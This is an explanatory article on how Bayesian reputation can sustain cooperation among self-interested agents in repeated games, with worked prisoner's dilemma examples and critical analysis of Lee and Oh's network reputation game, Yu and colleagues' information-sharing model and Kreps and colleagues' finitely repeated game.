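# When Bayesian reputation leads self-interested agents to cooperate in repeated games

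## Repeated games, reputation as a belief, and what convergence can mean

In a repeated game, agents face the same choice many times and can base later choices on what happened in earlier rounds. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use such games to study how cooperation could arise among agents that each pursue their own payoff, with no outside authority to enforce promises. Reputation matters when the agents are unsure whom they are dealing with. In the Bayesian approach, an agent's reputation is what others believe about its type or future conduct, given what they know of its past. They revise this belief by the rules of probability each time they see the agent act.

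In some models of repeated interaction, agents end up dealing honestly because good conduct improves their reputations and a good reputation is valuable. In others, agents keep defecting, a deceiver keeps a good reputation, or cooperation lasts only until an agent gains more by cheating. Telling these cases apart requires a few tools from game theory and some care with the word "convergence", which can refer to at least four different things.

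### Helping a partner, once and many times

Two agents meet in every round, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to help. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The table below shows the payoffs, with the row agent's first.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

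This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which helping is cooperation and refusing is defection. Mailath's *Reputation Effects* (2007) uses the same numbers, as do MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* lecture slides (2024), in which two partners choose between effort and shirking.

Refusing saves an agent the cost of 1 whatever its partner does. In a single meeting, both agents therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual refusal is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

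In a repeated game, refusing to cooperate today can reduce an agent's later payoffs. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one round later. A payoff of 2 in every round is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). The discount factor can also account for the risk that the relationship ends. Rasmusen (2006) points out in *Reputation and Repeated Games* that a game with a constant chance of ending in each round behaves like an endless discounted one, because the expected number of rounds still to come never shrinks. This does not hold when both players know in advance which round will be the last.

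If both agents follow grim trigger, they help until one refuses, then both refuse for ever. An agent that keeps helping earns 2/(1 − δ), while one that refuses today gets 3 at once and 0 in every later round. Helping is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. This threshold is what the helper loses by helping divided by what the partner gains. In Rasmusen's version of the game, where helping in effect takes 5 from the helper and gives the partner 10, the threshold is 1/2. The threat to refuse is credible because an agent whose partner will refuse for ever can do no better than refuse.

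Tit-for-tat, which starts by helping and then copies the partner's previous action, deters a first refusal at the same threshold but lacks this credibility. Punishing a refusal makes the two agents alternate endlessly, with only one helping in each round. At any δ above 1/3, that alternation is worth less to the wronged agent than ignoring the refusal and continuing to help.

Grim trigger is one of very many equilibria. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents in this game can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the table's outcomes yields, as long as each agent gets more than 0. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, proves this version in a few lines. In the proof, the agents play a pattern that produces the payoffs, and if either departs from it, both refuse from then on.

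The pattern can be quite lopsided. Suppose one agent helps in every round and its partner helps only in every second round, so that their average payoffs are 0.5 and 2.5. Grim punishment sustains even this arrangement once δ reaches about 0.77. Two agents that refuse in every round are also in equilibrium, at any δ, so patience makes cooperation possible but gives no reason to expect it. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) extends the point from payoffs to behavior, showing that equilibrium reasoning rules out virtually nothing an observer might see over a finite stretch of an endless game.

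### Types, and what a partner's actions reveal

People often describe the agents in a grim-trigger equilibrium as having a reputation for cooperating, which the first refusal destroys. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, treat this as an interpretation of the equilibrium that adds nothing to the formal analysis. After a hundred rounds of mutual help, the remaining game is identical to the original one, and the history makes help more likely in round 101 only because the agents' strategies happen to prescribe it. Mailath and Samuelson instead develop an approach that starts from uncertainty about who the partner is. Rasmusen draws the same contrast between a reputation for deciding to be good and a reputation for being good by nature.

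An agent's type is the private characteristic that others are unsure about, either its payoffs or a fixed rule it follows. A commitment type follows its rule regardless of its payoff, for instance by always helping or by playing tit-for-tat. An opportunist maximises its own payoff and cooperates only when doing so serves that goal. The distinction is not completely sharp, because an agent bound to a single action can also be described as one whose payoffs reward only that action. Reputation requires the partner to give each type some probability before play begins (the prior) and a revised probability after each action (the posterior).

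Suppose, then, that an agent is either honest or an opportunist, and that an observer gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Honest agents help with probability 0.95 in any round, since they occasionally slip, and opportunists with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule the posterior for honesty after one act of help is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

A long run of actions is easier to follow in odds. Each act of help multiplies the odds that the agent is honest by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, so five in a row turn even odds into roughly 10 to 1, a posterior of about 0.91. A refusal multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.4, or one eighth. One refusal after those five acts therefore lowers the posterior to about 0.55, and the agent must help five more times to get back above 0.91. If honest agents never slipped, a single refusal would have reduced the posterior to zero permanently.

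On average, the observer expects the next round to leave the belief unchanged. Before the first round, the posterior has a 0.775 probability of rising to 0.61 and a 0.225 probability of falling to 0.11, so its expected value is 0.5, the same as the prior. Beliefs with this property form a martingale and, as Mailath notes, they converge. Whether they converge to the truth depends on whether the types behave differently.

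If opportunists also help with probability 0.95, each action multiplies the odds by exactly 1, and the posterior stays at 0.5 through any number of rounds. The observer predicts the agent's behavior well but learns nothing about whether the agent is an opportunist. In a related example from Mailath, the posterior moves once and then stops, because the first good action rules out a type that never behaves well and the two remaining types act alike. A patient opportunist can have good reason to imitate in this way.

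### What the agents can see

All of this assumed perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees every past action correctly. Under imperfect monitoring, the agents see only signals that depend partly on chance. Suppose that help fails to arrive one time in ten, and that the agents can see whether it arrived but not whether the partner sent it. Two agents playing grim trigger, both helping faithfully, then have only about a 12 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without setting off the permanent punishment.

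Because the signals here are public, both agents know when punishment has begun, which keeps them coordinated. They lose this coordination when each agent sees its own private signals. An agent may then start punishing a failure that its partner doesn't know about, and to the partner the punishment looks like an unprovoked refusal to cooperate.

Private monitoring also means that an agent can have different reputations with different observers, even when they all apply Bayes' rule correctly. In the worked example, an observer who saw all six actions gives honesty a probability of 0.55, while one who arrived late and saw only the last act of help and the refusal gives it about 0.17.

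### Four things that can converge

Beliefs about a partner's type converge to the truth if the posterior probability of the partner's real type approaches 1 as the agents keep observing and updating.

Predictions can also converge, meaning that the probabilities an agent assigns to its partner's next action approach the partner's actual choice probabilities. Young (2016), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, distinguishes a strong sense, in which the prediction error goes to zero, from a weak sense, in which the average squared error goes to zero. The weak sense allows bad forecasts to continue, provided they become rare.

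Play converges if the agents' actions stop changing, as when both help in every round. In a looser sense, it converges if the long-run frequency of each action settles. A third criterion is that average payoffs approach those of some equilibrium of the repeated game. Young observes that this is very easy to satisfy, because by the folk theorem virtually any payoffs above the minimum qualify.

Finally, the make-up of a population converges if the shares of honest agents, opportunists and others stop changing. In this case, biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Once everyone has adopted such a strategy, no small group of newcomers with a different one can outperform it.

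None of these implies the others. In the earlier case of perfect imitation, predictions are accurate and the rate of help is steady, but the belief about type never leaves 0.5. Beliefs about type can also settle without making predictions accurate. If an agent reveals itself as an opportunist, its partner's belief is correct and final, but by the folk theorem a patient opportunist may go on to do almost anything, so the partner can still be badly wrong about the next move. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) describes games in which players correctly condition their forecasts on everything that past play has revealed about payoffs, and still mispredict almost every opponent they might face.

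Predictions can also be accurate when play never settles. For example, an agent that helps in odd rounds and refuses in even ones is perfectly predictable. Play can also converge on average when predictions don't improve. Foster and Young point to players who forecast from the opponent's past frequencies and then choose their best reply. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, these players' long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium although neither ever learns to predict the other, so an outsider who saw only the averages would wrongly think that they had.

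Settled play can also keep agents from seeing evidence that would correct their beliefs. If two agents would each return help but both start out expecting refusal, both refuse, and every round confirms what they expected. Their predictions are right, but neither learns that the other would have returned help. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) include this limit in their model in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*. Players are matched at random and update Bayesian priors using what they observe in their own matches, but they don't see what their opponents would have done in situations that did not arise.

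A population can keep changing even when its members have nothing left to learn. Suppose some agents always help, others always refuse, everyone knows which is which, and they meet at random. If a share x of them helps, a helper's average payoff is 3x − 1 and a refuser's is 3x. Refusers get 1 more whatever x is, so if agents copy those with higher payoffs, the share of helpers falls even though nobody ever holds a false belief. Conversely, the shares can stay fixed forever while each agent meets a stranger every round and starts again from its prior.

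*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that if players' initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies their opponents follow, Bayesian updating leads to accurate prediction in the long run. Agents that predict accurately and choose their best reply end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But permanent mutual refusal to cooperate is one such equilibrium, so even completely successful learning does not by itself select cooperation.

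### Kinds of cooperation, and trust

The phrase "true cooperation" comes from Lee and Oh's model of agents that ask their neighbours for information, where it means a truthful answer. More generally, an agent cooperates truly when it gives something up to deliver what it led its partner to expect. In false cooperation, the agent appears to do this but does not deliver. This is impossible in the running example with perfect monitoring, because the partner sees at once whether help has come. It becomes possible when the partner has to act on something it cannot yet check, such as an answer to a question, or when a failure to help looks the same as bad luck.

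Cooperation that an agent keeps up only while it benefits from doing so is a different category, because it concerns the agent's reasons and not what the partner receives. An opportunist in a grim-trigger equilibrium does give up 1, and its partner gets 3. But suppose that in one round helping means giving up more than usual. By refusing, the agent keeps that amount but loses future cooperation worth 2δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 that future is worth 2, so the opportunist refuses once helping means giving up more than 2, while a commitment type still helps. Up to that round the two may have identical histories, in which case Bayesian updating on those histories could not have told them apart. An opportunist may even plan for such a round, cooperating to build trust that it can later profit from betraying, which economists call milking a reputation.

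Reputation is a belief about an agent, while trust is a partner's willingness to risk something based on what it believes. Suppose a partner must pay first, in the hope of a return worth 3. After the five acts of help in the worked example, it expects the agent to help with a probability of about 0.92, so its expected return is about 2.75. The same reputation therefore justifies a payment of 1 but not a payment of 2.8. Trust also does not always require a good opinion of the other's character. An agent may know for certain that its partner is an opportunist and still rely on it, if it also knows that the partner's δ is above 1/3 and that both of them are playing grim trigger.

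## Asking a neighbour for information: Lee and Oh's reputation game on a network

An agent on a large network may have to deal with a stranger whose past it doesn't know, so it can ask a neighbour who may know more. Finding the answer takes the neighbour some effort and earns it no money, and it may reply truthfully, make something up or refuse. Lee and Oh (2014), in *Convergence of True Cooperations in Bayesian Reputation Game*, claimed that true cooperation, here a truthful answer, persists when agents play this game indefinitely, even if they are free to become dishonest and no central authority keeps track of them. Lee (2014), in *Reputation Computation in Social Networks and Its Applications*, gives the payoffs, derivation and simulations behind this claim.

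### The payoffs from one question

Each agent keeps a private reputation score r for every neighbour. The score starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. The agent also estimates the neighbour's degree, which is the number of links the neighbour has. Let d be this degree as a fraction of the highest degree among the agent's neighbours, so that the best-connected neighbour has d = 1. The value that the agent places on a successful exchange is then

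f = d × (r + 1)/2.

The neighbour works out its own f in the same way, from the asker's score and degree.

Asking reduces an agent's payoff by k = d × log₁₀((r + 3)/2), on the reasoning that reputable and well-connected agents are harder to approach. Answering truthfully reduces the neighbour's payoff by c, the logarithm of 1 plus its own relative degree, because it has to gather the information from its own neighbours. Lee plots c with logarithms to base 5, so c lies between 0 and 0.43. There is no such deduction for lying or refusing. In the table, each column uses the f of the agent named at its head.

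| Outcome | Asker's payoff | Neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 | 0 |
| True answer (honest type only) | f − k | f − c |
| False answer (dishonest type only) | −f − k | f |
| Refusal (either type) | −f − k | −f |

These types differ slightly from the commitment types and opportunists described earlier. Lee's honest type will refuse to answer if answering would lower its payoff too much, but it cannot lie. The dishonest type cannot tell the truth, even when doing so would give it a higher payoff.

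A dishonest agent gets f by lying and −f by refusing, so it lies. An honest agent gets f − c by answering and −f by refusing, so it answers whenever c < 2f. Neither choice depends on the future. In the prisoner's dilemma of helping and refusing, an agent in a single meeting does best to refuse. Here a refusal brings an immediate loss, because Lee counts the asker's appreciation or disappointment as part of the neighbour's payoff. This appreciation is an immediate reward, although Lee describes the model as having no immediate reward for actions.

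### Choosing whom to ask

An asker doesn't know its neighbours' types. If it believes a neighbour is honest with probability p, and expects honest agents to answer and dishonest ones to lie, its expected payoff from asking that neighbour is (2p − 1)f − k. It asks the neighbour with the highest expected payoff, or nobody if the payoff is negative for all of them.

Lee finds p geometrically. Plot each neighbour as a point with coordinates r and d, and draw the line r + 2d = 1. A neighbour on the line has p = 0.5, one above it has a higher p and one below it a lower p. A point's distance from the line is |r + 2d − 1|/√5, which is at most 2/√5. Dividing the distance by that maximum gives |r + 2d − 1|/2, and the formula becomes

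p = ½ (1 ± |r + 2d − 1|/2),

with a plus above the line and a minus below it. The sign and the absolute value cancel, leaving

p = (r + 2d + 1)/4.

Before anyone has asked it anything, the best-connected neighbour has r = 0 and d = 1, so its p is 0.75. Asking it yields 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.176, or about 0.07. The table compares this neighbour with three others.

| r | d | p | f | k | Expected payoff from asking |
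|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Whether a neighbour is worth asking depends heavily on its degree. A neighbour with a score of 0 is worth asking only if its d is above 0.85, and one with a perfect score of 1 only if its d is above 0.30. If an agent's best-connected neighbour has 100 links, the agent will therefore never ask a neighbour with 25 links, however truthful that neighbour has been.

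Bayes' rule would give quite different values of p. Suppose the asker knows that half of all agents are honest and that degree has no bearing on honesty. Before the first question, p is 0.5 for every neighbour, so 2p − 1 is zero and the expected payoff from asking is −k. No agent would ask a question unless it was willing to lose k as an experiment. In Lee's game the questions start only because p is higher for well-connected agents.

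Bayes' rule would also respond much faster to an answer. Only honest agents give true answers and only dishonest ones give false answers, so if types are fixed, one answer that the asker could check would move the posterior to 1 or 0. Lee's p changes gradually, and a neighbour's connections can outweigh its record. The best-connected neighbour still has p = 0.5 after its score falls to −1, the same as an untested neighbour with half as many links.

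Lee describes Bayesian games as games in which players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the formula for p contains neither a prior nor the probability of an action given a type. The game is Bayesian in the weaker sense that agents act on probabilities about hidden types. Lee does use Bayesian updating elsewhere in the thesis, to estimate how many links a neighbour has.

An earlier model with almost the same decision tree does apply the rule to honesty. Nurmi (2005), in *Bayesian game theory in practice*, considers a buyer on an auction site who must pay before the seller delivers. Each seller behaves honestly in some fraction θ of its sales. The buyer starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it after each sale, much as one would estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses. It buys if its best estimate of θ times the item's value to it is at least the price. For example,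 a buyer that began with no view about θ and has seen eight honest sales out of ten, all at the same price, estimates θ at 0.8 and will pay up to 80 for an item worth 100 to it.

With enough sales, the estimate approaches the true θ if the seller doesn't change it. But Nurmi deliberately leaves open how sellers choose θ. The model therefore explains how buyers learn about honesty, but not why a self-interested seller would be honest. Lee takes up that question by letting agents choose their type.

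### Truth, and the number of lies an asker tolerates

Suppose that an asker keeps returning to a neighbour that tells the truth, and never returns to one that has lied n times. A neighbour that always tells the truth earns f − c in every round, worth (f − c)/(1 − δ) in total. One that always lies earns f in each of n rounds and nothing afterwards, which is worth f(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). The truth pays better when f − c > f(1 − δⁿ), or

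c < fδⁿ.

For a neighbour with f = 0.5 and a relative degree of 0.2, answering lowers its payoff by c = 0.113. If the asker tolerates two lies, the neighbour tells the truth only if δ² exceeds 0.113/0.5, which requires a δ above about 0.48. The threshold falls to 0.23 if the first lie ends the relationship, and rises to 0.74 with five lies and 0.86 with ten. Lee concludes that n has no upper bound, since sufficiently patient agents will tell the truth however many lies their partners tolerate. This is correct only if c is smaller than f. When c is larger, lying gives the neighbour a higher payoff at every δ.

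A well-connected agent can easily be in that position. For an agent with the maximum cost of 0.43, δ must exceed 0.93 when f = 0.5 and n = 2. Before any scores have changed, f is half the asker's relative degree, so this agent has no reason to tell the truth to any asker whose d is below 0.86. The formula for p directs questions to the best-connected neighbours, who tend to be the hardest to keep honest because of the cost function.

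The liar's payoff is also a problem. Lee gives the liar f because it believes the asker is grateful and has not noticed the lie. Yet the model lets both agents see what the other did, and the asker lowers the liar's score straight after the round. A neighbour that expects to lose the asker after n lies already knows that the asker notices them, so it can hardly expect gratitude for each one. If the asker noticed a lie at once and showed no appreciation, the liar would receive nothing, and telling the truth would give a higher payoff in a single round whenever f is greater than c.

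If the asker instead discovers each lie with probability 0.5 and leaves after discovering two, the δ needed for always telling the truth to beat always lying rises from 0.48 to 0.64 in the same example. If the asker discovers only one lie in ten, the required δ rises to 0.90. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) also allows for undetected lies. Its agents exchange true and false statements about one another, and each agent's belief about another's honesty can be read as a count of the honest and dishonest statements it *believes* the other has made. An undetected lie therefore improves the liar's reputation.

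The comparison omits the neighbour's best plan. If the asker leaves only after the second lie, the neighbour can lie once and tell the truth from then on. At δ = 0.9 in the worked example, this plan is worth 3.98, compared with 3.87 for constant truth and 0.95 for two lies followed by exclusion. In general, if the asker leaves after the nth lie, an opportunist gains by telling n − 1 lies before it becomes truthful, and it then stays truthful if c < fδ. This condition does not depend on n, so in the example any δ above 0.23 is enough to make the neighbour truthful eventually. But when n is 2 or more, always telling the truth is never its best plan.

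The asker is worse off if good conduct can repair a reputation. The neighbour could then lie, tell the truth until the asker trusted it again, and repeat the cycle. Salehi-Abari and White, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, call such agents con-man agents and report that they can exploit several published trust and reputation models if they know how the model works. Whether this would work in Lee's game depends on how much a true answer raises r and how much a lie lowers it. Lee has askers adjust the score according to their payoffs, but doesn't specify by how much.

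The missing rule also matters for n, the number of lies an asker tolerates. That number should follow from how the asker changes r, and therefore its expected payoff from asking. The best-connected neighbour stops being worth asking once its score drops below about −0.26. If the asker added its payoff from one lie, −0.68, to a starting score of 0, it would never ask that neighbour again. Lee instead sets n separately, at 2 in most of the simulations.

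### What happened in the simulations

Lee ran the game on a randomly generated network of 500 agents and 5,000 links, so each agent had 20 neighbours on average. The network was scale-free, meaning a few agents had many links and most had few. Half of the agents were honest, half were dishonest, and all scores began at 0. In every round, each agent picked its most promising neighbour and decided whether to ask it for information. If it asked, the neighbour chose a response and the asker revised the neighbour's score.

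In the first experiment, agents could not change type. Lee tried discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. True answers became the norm after about 15 rounds, and honest agents stopped refusing to answer after about 20. False answers fell to about 10 per cent of responses and stayed there. By then, almost 90 per cent of the agents receiving questions were honest.

Half of the population was still dishonest, so no agent had become honest. Askers had only stopped going to the dishonest agents, as Lee acknowledges. Patience isn't needed to explain the result, since honest agents in this game answer even in a single meeting if c < 2f. An honest neighbour is also easy to find on such a network. If types are distributed at random, the chance that all of an agent's ten neighbours are dishonest is less than one in a thousand.

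The types may not have been distributed at random, though. Lee made the 250 lowest-numbered agents honest and the other 250 dishonest. Many methods of generating scale-free networks add agents one at a time, and the earliest tend to collect the most links. If Lee's generator did this and numbered agents in order of arrival, the honest agents probably had more links. That would have considerably favoured a formula that treats degree as evidence of honesty. Rerunning the game with the types shuffled would show whether this affected the results.

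The second experiment compared agents that could decline to ask with agents that had to ask their best available neighbour in every round. Lee averaged each agent's scores among its neighbours and added up these averages over the network. In both versions the total started at 0, fell while agents tried out their neighbours, then rose and levelled off after about ten rounds. It ended higher when agents had to ask. Lee attributes this to agents trying more neighbours when they had to ask, which gave them more chances to find a good one. An agent that starts with its best-connected neighbour and gets a lie may indeed consider nobody else worth asking, because an untested neighbour needs a d above 0.85.

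Lee and Oh report that average reputations rose during the game, but the changes were small. Lee plots the total on a scale from −7 to 2. Over 500 agents, that is an average between −0.014 and 0.004, when scores could range from −1 to 1. The changes were small partly because most of an agent's neighbours never ask it anything, so their scores for it stay at 0.

The third experiment tested whether self-interest can make agents honest. Whenever an agent received a question, it could switch to the type with the higher expected payoff. False answers disappeared, and every agent that still received questions answered truthfully. More agents became honest when δ was higher and when n was lower, as the condition c < fδⁿ predicts. Lee found that truthful answering could become established once δ was above about 0.48. This happens to match the threshold in the worked example, but the match doesn't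 confirm the formula, because each pair of agents has its own f and c and therefore its own threshold.

The number of agents asking also fell, from all 500 at the start until it met the number of honest agents. An agent that stops asking avoids being deceived but gives up the information it wanted, and it disappears from the statistics on answers. The proportion of true answers can therefore reach 100 per cent on a network where many agents have given up asking. Lee concludes that true cooperation eventually emerges in any distributed system of agents that value reputation, care about the future and know that others are judging them. The third experiment supports the narrower claim that, when askers notice lies and leave after a fixed number of them, patient agents with low enough costs tell the truth to those who still ask.

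### Leaving a bad partner

Both experiments with unforced asking depend on partner choice, which can raise the rate of cooperation in two ways. It can direct interactions towards agents that would have cooperated anyway, as happened with fixed types. It can also give an opportunist a reason to cooperate, because the opportunist loses future payoffs if its partner leaves. Either effect could produce a higher cooperation rate, so distinguishing them requires checking whether the same agents behave differently when their partners can leave.

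Earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma also studied partner choice. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let agents choose and refuse partners according to the payoffs they expected, while the agents' strategies evolved. In a large population, a defector may escape punishment by moving from one partner to the next, but in a small one it risks running out of partners. In some of the populations that emerged, agents tended to defect a few times and cooperate from then on. An opportunist in Lee's game would behave the same way if its partner overlooked the first few lies.

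The threat to leave deters lying less when the neighbour can earn something elsewhere. Lee assumes that a neighbour earns nothing once the asker has gone. Suppose instead that it can earn w per round elsewhere, perhaps by lying to newcomers. If the asker will leave after the next lie, the neighbour tells the truth when c < δ(f − w). With f = 0.5 and c = 0.113, raising w from 0 to 0.25 doubles the required δ, from 0.23 to 0.45. If w is above 0.387, which is what a true answer earns, the neighbour will lie however patient it is.

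In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can end their association and live alone. They find that this option improves the prospects for cooperation if the payoff from living alone is neither too high nor too low. Separation is a weak punishment when that payoff is too high, and a victim has little reason to leave when it is too low. They also find that, for some payoffs, a stable population can contain both defectors and conditional cooperators, even though players are free to leave.

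### When agents cannot choose their partners

It is easier to tell whether reputation changes behavior when agents cannot choose whom they meet. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2015) studies such a case. The agents all estimate the same unknown quantities from noisy measurements. In each round, neighbouring agents are randomly paired, and each decides whether to send its current estimate to the other. Sending has a cost c, and receiving a partner's estimate has a benefit b because it reduces the agent's error. An agent that sends an estimate always sends its real one, so it cannot fake cooperation.

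If the agents don't use history, neither shares, because sending only brings the sender a cost. If b exceeds c for both, this is the prisoner's dilemma again. If b is below c for both, not sharing is also better for the pair.

Yu and colleagues add a reputation score θ between 0 and 1. After each meeting, an agent replaces its partner's θ with rθ + (1 − r)a, where a is 1 if the partner shared and 0 if it did not, and r is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the score changes. Scores have a small positive minimum, because otherwise a long period without sharing could leave the network permanently uncooperative. An agent then estimates the probability that its partner will share as the product of the partner's score and the score the partner gives it. Sharing today raises the agent's own score, and so raises its estimate of the chance that the partner will share later.

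The condition for sharing follows from a comparison of two plans, always sharing and never sharing with the same partner. Always sharing costs c/(1 − δ) in total. After s rounds, the agent's score is higher by 1 − rˢ than if it had never shared, and this is worth (1 − rˢ)θb in that round. Adding up the discounted gains shows that sharing pays when

b/c > χ/θ, where χ = (1 − δr)/(δ(1 − r)).

Yu and colleagues ran their simulations with δ = 0.99 and r = 0.95, which makes χ about 1.2. An agent shares with a partner of perfect reputation if the benefit is at least 1.2 times the cost. The benefit must be at least 2.4 times the cost for a partner with θ = 0.5, and at least 12 times for one with the minimum score of 0.1.

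Under this rule, a long memory also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If r is close to 0, the score reflects little more than the last action, and for a partner with a perfect score the condition becomes δ > c/b. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that is the grim-trigger threshold of 1/3. At r = 0.95, the same benefit and cost require a δ above 0.91, because good conduct takes many rounds to improve the score, which delays the agent's reward.

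Here reputation changes what a given agent does. Without the scores, the same agents, with the same payoffs and randomly chosen partners, share nothing. However, the incentive depends on simplifying assumptions. When deciding, each agent assumes that it will keep meeting the same partner, that the partner's score and its own estimate will not change, and that it will repeat its current action. It also judges b by the largest benefit a partner's estimate could bring. Yu and colleagues examine whether the agents' estimates remain stable. They don't look for an equilibrium, so they don't show that sharing is the best reply to what partners actually do. Their "belief" is a smoothed record of actions, and the model has no hidden types and doesn't use Bayes' rule.

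Sharing need not continue at a high rate either. As agents' estimates improve, they gain less from seeing another agent's estimate, while the cost of sending one stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the probability of sharing is at most a constant divided by c. They count this decline as a success because agents avoid the cost of messages that are no longer worth sending. When c is large enough, self-interested agents have a lower total cost of errors and transmission than agents forced to share every time.

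A simulation with 20 agents gave the pattern Lee and Oh expected. The protocol did as well as compulsory sharing when the transmission cost was low, and as well as no sharing when it was high. It did somewhat worse at costs from about 0.01 to 0.1. When agents had to estimate the benefit as they went along, using their own data, the range where it did worse was much wider and began at a cost of about 0.0001.

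## A prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

Agents in Lee's game and in Yu and colleagues' network cooperate because they expect to keep meeting. When two agents know which round will be their last, they lose that reason to cooperate in the last round and, by a simple argument, seem to lose it in every earlier round too.

Suppose two opportunists play the game of helping and refusing exactly ten times and add up their payoffs without discounting. In round 10, refusing saves each of them 1, and the partner has no later round in which to respond, so both refuse whatever has happened before. In round 9, both know that helping cannot win help in round 10 and only lowers the helper's payoff, so they refuse again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to round 1. Rasmusen shows that every Nash equilibrium of this game also leads to constant refusal,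 so even threats that the agents would not want to carry out cannot sustain cooperation.

People rarely play this way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note that in many experiments both players cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than they would by constantly refusing. Constant refusal also does poorly against some partners. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always refuses gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while one that helps for nine rounds and refuses in the tenth gets 21 in total. Even a small chance of meeting such a partner might therefore change what an opportunist should do.

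### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Kreps and colleagues call their players Row and Column. Column is an opportunist, and both players know it. With a small probability q, Row is a commitment type that plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise Row is an opportunist. Only Row knows which. They solve the game using sequential equilibrium, in which every choice is the best one from that point on, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

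With two rounds, the reasoning again starts at the end. An opportunist refuses in round 2 in either role. An opportunist Row also refuses in round 1, because Column will refuse in round 2 anyway. Only a tit-for-tat Row helps in round 1, and in round 2 it copies what Column did. If Column helps and then refuses, it gets 2 + 3 from a tit-for-tat Row and −1 from an opportunist, which is worth 5q − (1 − q), or 6q − 1. If it refuses twice, it gets 3 from a tit-for-tat Row and nothing from an opportunist, which is worth 3q. Column therefore does at least as well by helping first if

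6q − 1 ≥ 3q, or q ≥ 1/3.

Put differently, Column gives up 1 for certain, and gets 3 back only if Row is a tit-for-tat type.

Adding a third round leaves this threshold unchanged, because an opportunist Row still has no reason to return help when only the last round remains. Adding a fourth lowers it to 1/9. Suppose q is 0.2. An opportunist Row would like Column to help in round 2, but Column will do so only if it then believes the probability of tit-for-tat is at least 1/3. If opportunists always helped in round 1, Column's belief would stay at 0.2 after seeing help, and it would refuse to help in round 2. If they never helped in round 1, Column would treat help as proof of tit-for-tat, so an opportunist could profit by helping.

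In equilibrium, an opportunist Row helps in round 1 with probability 0.5. Row's total probability of helping is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so help raises Column's belief to 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. At that belief Column is indifferent, and it helps in round 2 one time in three, which makes up for the 1 that an opportunist Row gave up. A Row of either type that helped in round 1 also returns Column's first act of help in round 2. By helping in round 1, Column therefore gives up 1 for a 0.6 probability of receiving 3, an expected gain of 1.8 before subtracting the 1. For any q below 1/3, the probability that Row returns this help is 3q, so Column does at least as well by helping in round 1 if 9q ≥ 1.

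The longer game lowers the threshold because an opportunist Row can now gain by imitating tit-for-tat, so Column can get help in return even from an opportunist.

### How long the imitation lasts

Kreps and colleagues show that refusals must be rare if the game is long enough. They do not describe the equilibrium in full, because play near the end is very complicated. Their argument is easier to follow with the payoffs of the helping game.

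Once both players know that Row is an opportunist, backward induction applies and each gets 0 from then on. An opportunist Row reveals its type if it does anything that tit-for-tat would not do. So after Column refuses, an opportunist Row refuses too, because helping would reveal its type and lower its payoff by 1.

Column can limit its risk by helping until Row first refuses and refusing from then on. With n rounds to go, this strategy earns 2n against tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 against an opportunist, so it is worth at least 2qn − 1. Only the possible gain grows with n. If Column has just refused, it must first help once without return, which lowers the minimum to 2q(n − 1) − 2.

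An opportunist Row can secure most of the same gain by playing tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player never ends up more than 4 behind its partner. Row's payoff is therefore at least 2q(n − 1) − 6. If Row refuses when tit-for-tat would help, it gets at most 3 and then nothing. If it helps, it gets at least −1 in this round and 2q(n − 2) − 6 in the rest. Helping is certainly better when

2q(n − 2) − 7 > 3, or n > 5/q + 2.

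Until then the two types of Row act alike, and Column's belief stays at q.

Column may still refuse occasionally during this phase, but each refusal provokes one from Row and lowers Column's total payoff. Kreps and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player refuses. The limit depends on the payoffs and on q but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, the limit is 16/q + 6.

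| Probability of tit-for-tat (q) | Row returns help while more than this many rounds remain | Most rounds with a refusal, however long the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 166 |
| 0.01 | 502 | 1,606 |
| 0.001 | 5,002 | 16,006 |

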